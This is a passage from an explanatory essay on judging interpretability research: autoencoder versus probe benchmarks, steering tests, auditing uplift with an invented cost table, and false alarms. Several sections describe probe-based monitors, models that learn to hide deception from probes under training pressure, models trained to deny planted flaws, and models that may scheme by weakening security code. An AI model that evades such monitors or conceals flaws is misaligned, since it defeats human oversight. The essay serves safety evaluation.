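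The same work can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The discovery of a board representation inside Othello-GPT gave engineers no tool and would not have met an 18-month deadline. Google DeepMind's team would ask whether success on such a small network makes success on a chatbot more likely. Orgad and colleagues would probably rate the discovery low, but they consider such exploratory work essential because others can build on it.

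They place the AlphaZero study among the examples with both a precise action and good evidence. The study is incomplete by Casper's standard because it had no control group for the grandmasters.

### The test of sparse autoencoders

Doubts about the field's usefulness predate these standards. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed benefits and argued that other methods would probably achieve most of them better. In a later review of the post, Segerie stood by its advice on priorities but was more hopeful about interpretability, largely because of sparse autoencoders. Many researchers shared that hope, and in 2025 several teams tested it by comparing sparse autoencoders with ordinary methods.

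Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a task where they expected them to do well, which was detecting prompts from users who intend harm, including prompts that use jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers thought that a probe restricted to a few interpretable autoencoder features would be less likely to do this and would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

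The linear probe scored about 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder contributed to the problem by discarding useful information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals, compared with 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

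The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the published scores slightly understate the autoencoder's contribution. The researchers also came to doubt their prediction, because even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe if harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. They still gave autoencoder research a lower priority because other teams were getting similar results.

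One of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), which compared probes across many datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or unreliable labels, where autoencoders seemed likely to have an advantage. Averaged over the datasets, autoencoder probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in every condition.

Adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods also did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. This may be the more important result for practitioners, because a tool that is worse on average can still be worth keeping if it sometimes succeeds where the others fail. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern of promising results that disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. For instance, autoencoder features helped them spot faulty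 datasets, but so did reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

### Steering, detection and word counts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score was

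3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing. In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept, and a score of 0.5 was no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
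| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from a list of their own features. Another language model had written the labels for those features, and the labels seem to explain much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so on this test the feature was hardly more useful than a method that uses no information from inside the network.

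Better selection did not help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly because the labels were still poor. They labelled features using the tags people add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On topics from several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA but worse than prompting.

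This is good evidence that AxBench underrated autoencoders, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench's original concepts and did not retrain LoRA on their own, simpler ones. Prompting scored higher on the simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. They also started from features that matched a tag well, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts from a concept, which may not have a good feature. They regard feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

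Before these comparisons, researchers had mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a given number of active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can be misleading. On artificial data built from known features, three of the four leading designs tested explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on proxy tasks.

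The team still expects autoencoders to be useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, as in the early stages of the Sonnet 4.5 investigation. Comparing probes for a known concept can't measure that benefit.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

In *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug with print statements, which give a few scattered clues at a time. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer never thought to check. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than tricks that happen to work on current ones, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

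A rule that every project must pay off within a few years might have excluded Newton's work, since he could hardly have explained in advance how a theory of motion would change the world. Orgad and colleagues report that David Bau similarly defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical insights. Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, has also defended theoretical work on interpretability, so a researcher can insist on strong baselines without requiring every project to have an application.

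Some discoveries about neural networks have had unplanned uses. Language models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. According to Orgad and colleagues, this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later network architecture. But a few successes do not show how often such research leads to practical uses. The same paper cites a study of citations to interpretability research, which found that most of these citations credit ideas and few credit a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

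Cammarata gives a different reason to keep the ambitious aim, which is that autoencoders may have been the wrong way to pursue it. When researchers first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. If large language models are similar, the failures of 2025 are better evidence about autoencoders than about whether people can understand networks. Someone would still have to show that interpretable neurons help people do something they couldn't do before.

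Google DeepMind's team replies that partial understanding has already proved useful, while complete understanding still seems far away. It says it isn't asking others to stop ambitious work, and that it can't rule out such work succeeding with more time. The team also accepts research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers regularly test what they have learned on a proxy task.

Much of this disagreement is about how the field should divide its effort, which no experiment on a single tool can settle. It is easier to say what evidence a particular claim needs. Anyone who recommends a tool to auditors should show that auditors do better with it. Someone who explains how a network adds two numbers should show that the explanation is correct, by predicting what happens when they alter the parts involved, but doesn't need to show that it has a practical use.

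A more troubling objection to practical standards is that people can improve a proxy without getting closer to the goal. This happened with reconstruction scores, and it could happen with the newer proxies. AuditBench's most successful method did well mainly on models whose flaws came from training documents. A team that refined this method would rank higher, but might get no better at finding a motive that no training document describes.

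Google DeepMind's test for a good proxy offers some protection if researchers repeat it as their methods change. Smith and colleagues add that researchers should be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability, so that others can compete on it with any method. It also helps to reserve some tasks for testing and to include behaviour that nobody planted, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

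### Goals for testing

The most direct measure of a testing tool is how many real failures it finds. A failure is real if nobody planted it, it occurs in a model that people use or plan to use, and testers can confirm it from the model's behaviour. A companion post by Google DeepMind's team explains that this goal suits interpretability because white-box tools are good at suggesting explanations but poor at being complete. They are therefore better suited to gathering evidence about a particular bad action than to proving that a model is aligned. For example, they could help testers judge whether a model that weakened some security code was scheming or confused.

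Uplift should be measured against the best black-box method, with the same budget. If B is that method, T is the new tool and F is the event that the auditor finds the flaw, then

uplift = P(F | B and T) − P(F | B),

where the auditor in the second case spends the money saved on more of B. The tool doesn't have to beat B on its own, because it can still help if it finds different flaws. For methods that use a model's internals to improve its training, the main rival is better training data, which Google DeepMind's team considers an extremely strong baseline.

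Compute use matters most for monitors, since developers may want to run them on every conversation. A probe needs very little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. Developers could use probes as a first filter and send only the flagged conversations to a slower investigator. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

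The slower investigator also has to avoid reporting problems in models that have none, and AuditBench can't test whether it does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations and scanned its brain. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because it tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for chance matches.

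Interpretability tools can raise false alarms. If an auditor searches 16,000 features for any that respond to deception, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to by chance, about 16 will look suspicious in an honest model. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running a tool on a random network and on a model known to be harmless is therefore an easy and useful check.

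Testers also need to know whether a tool keeps working when a model is trained against it. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become more honest, or it may represent deception in a way the probe misses. Google DeepMind's team expects enough training pressure to break any method that uses internals to shape training. Developers can accidentally create a weaker version of this pressure if they train several models and release the one that scores best on the tool. AuditBench's target models were trained to deny their flaws in conversation, but not to evade white-box tools. A stricter test would be to train a flawed model to keep its flaw while making the tool less likely to detect it, and then repeat the audit.

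### One invented tool and four baselines

Suppose a company builds a new activation-to-text tool and tests it on 100 models, half of which have a planted flaw. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Method | Flaws found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 15 | 2 | $20 |
| Chat and an older white-box tool | 12 | 5 | $150 |
| Chat and the new tool | 24 | 6 | $200 |
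| Chat and automated prompts | 27 | 3 | $60 |
| Chat, automated prompts and the new tool | 33 | 7 | $240 |
| Chat and many more automated prompts | 31 | 4 | $240 |

An auditor who already uses automated prompts would find fewer flaws by switching to the company's new tool, and would pay more than three times as much. The new tool does find more flaws than chat alone, 24 instead of 15, and the company could truthfully announce that its tool finds twice as many as the older one.

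The auditor could instead use both, which raises the number of flaws found from 27 to 33 out of 50, or by 12 percentage points. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the extra $180 per audit. Spending that money on more automated prompts would raise the number found to 31. The remaining advantage is two flaws, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the two results are independent. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the tool is worth its price.

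Most alarms would be false if flaws were rare. If one model in 100 has the flaw, only about one alarm in 22 would be correct with the combination that includes the tool, compared with about one in 14 with the larger set of automated prompts. The test set doesn't show this problem because half of its models are flawed.

The two methods may find different flaws, though, so comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose that five of the 33 appear only in situations that automated prompts never create, and that five are too many to be chance. An auditor worried about those situations would have good reason to buy the tool, even though the overall uplift is small. The company should then train the five models to evade the tool and test them again. If the tool no longer found their flaws, auditors could still use it on models that had never been trained against it, but for models that had, a clean result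 would be only weak evidence that they had no flaws.

### Goals for extraction

People who extract a world model need to know whether their description is faithful to the network. Orgad and colleagues suggest a test for a claim about how a network sorts a list. If researchers have found the part that compares two items, they should be able to alter it and make the network swap those two items without changing anything else. The description should also fit the trained network much better than it fits a random one.

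The goal of describing a network accurately can conflict with the goal of describing the world accurately. The formula for dark matter that Cranmer and colleagues extracted was more accurate than the network on data outside the training range. That makes it more useful to an astronomer, but less useful to an auditor who wants to predict the network's mistakes, because the formula doesn't reproduce some of them.

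Coverage is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of what a large network knows. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, an autoencoder could explain most of the variation and still miss over 90% of the features. Researchers can estimate coverage by hiding some known facts from whoever does the extraction and counting how many appear in the result. They should also report which parts they didn't test and give more weight to gaps that could do harm, since an extracted street map missing one bridge may be worse than one missing ten quiet lanes.

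To show that the knowledge is new, researchers need to compare it with what experts already know and with what they could have learned more easily. Easier methods include analysing the training data directly, varying the network's inputs and, for a language model, asking the model. The Alzheimer's study did better on the first comparison than on the second, because scientists could have measured fragment lengths without a network.

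New knowledge is most valuable if it improves a decision. Orgad and colleagues point out that even correct explanations do not reliably help people perform better, so researchers have to test explanations with the people who will use them. To test the fragment-length score, researchers would give some doctors the score along with the usual blood tests and others only the usual tests, then compare how many patients each group diagnosed correctly.
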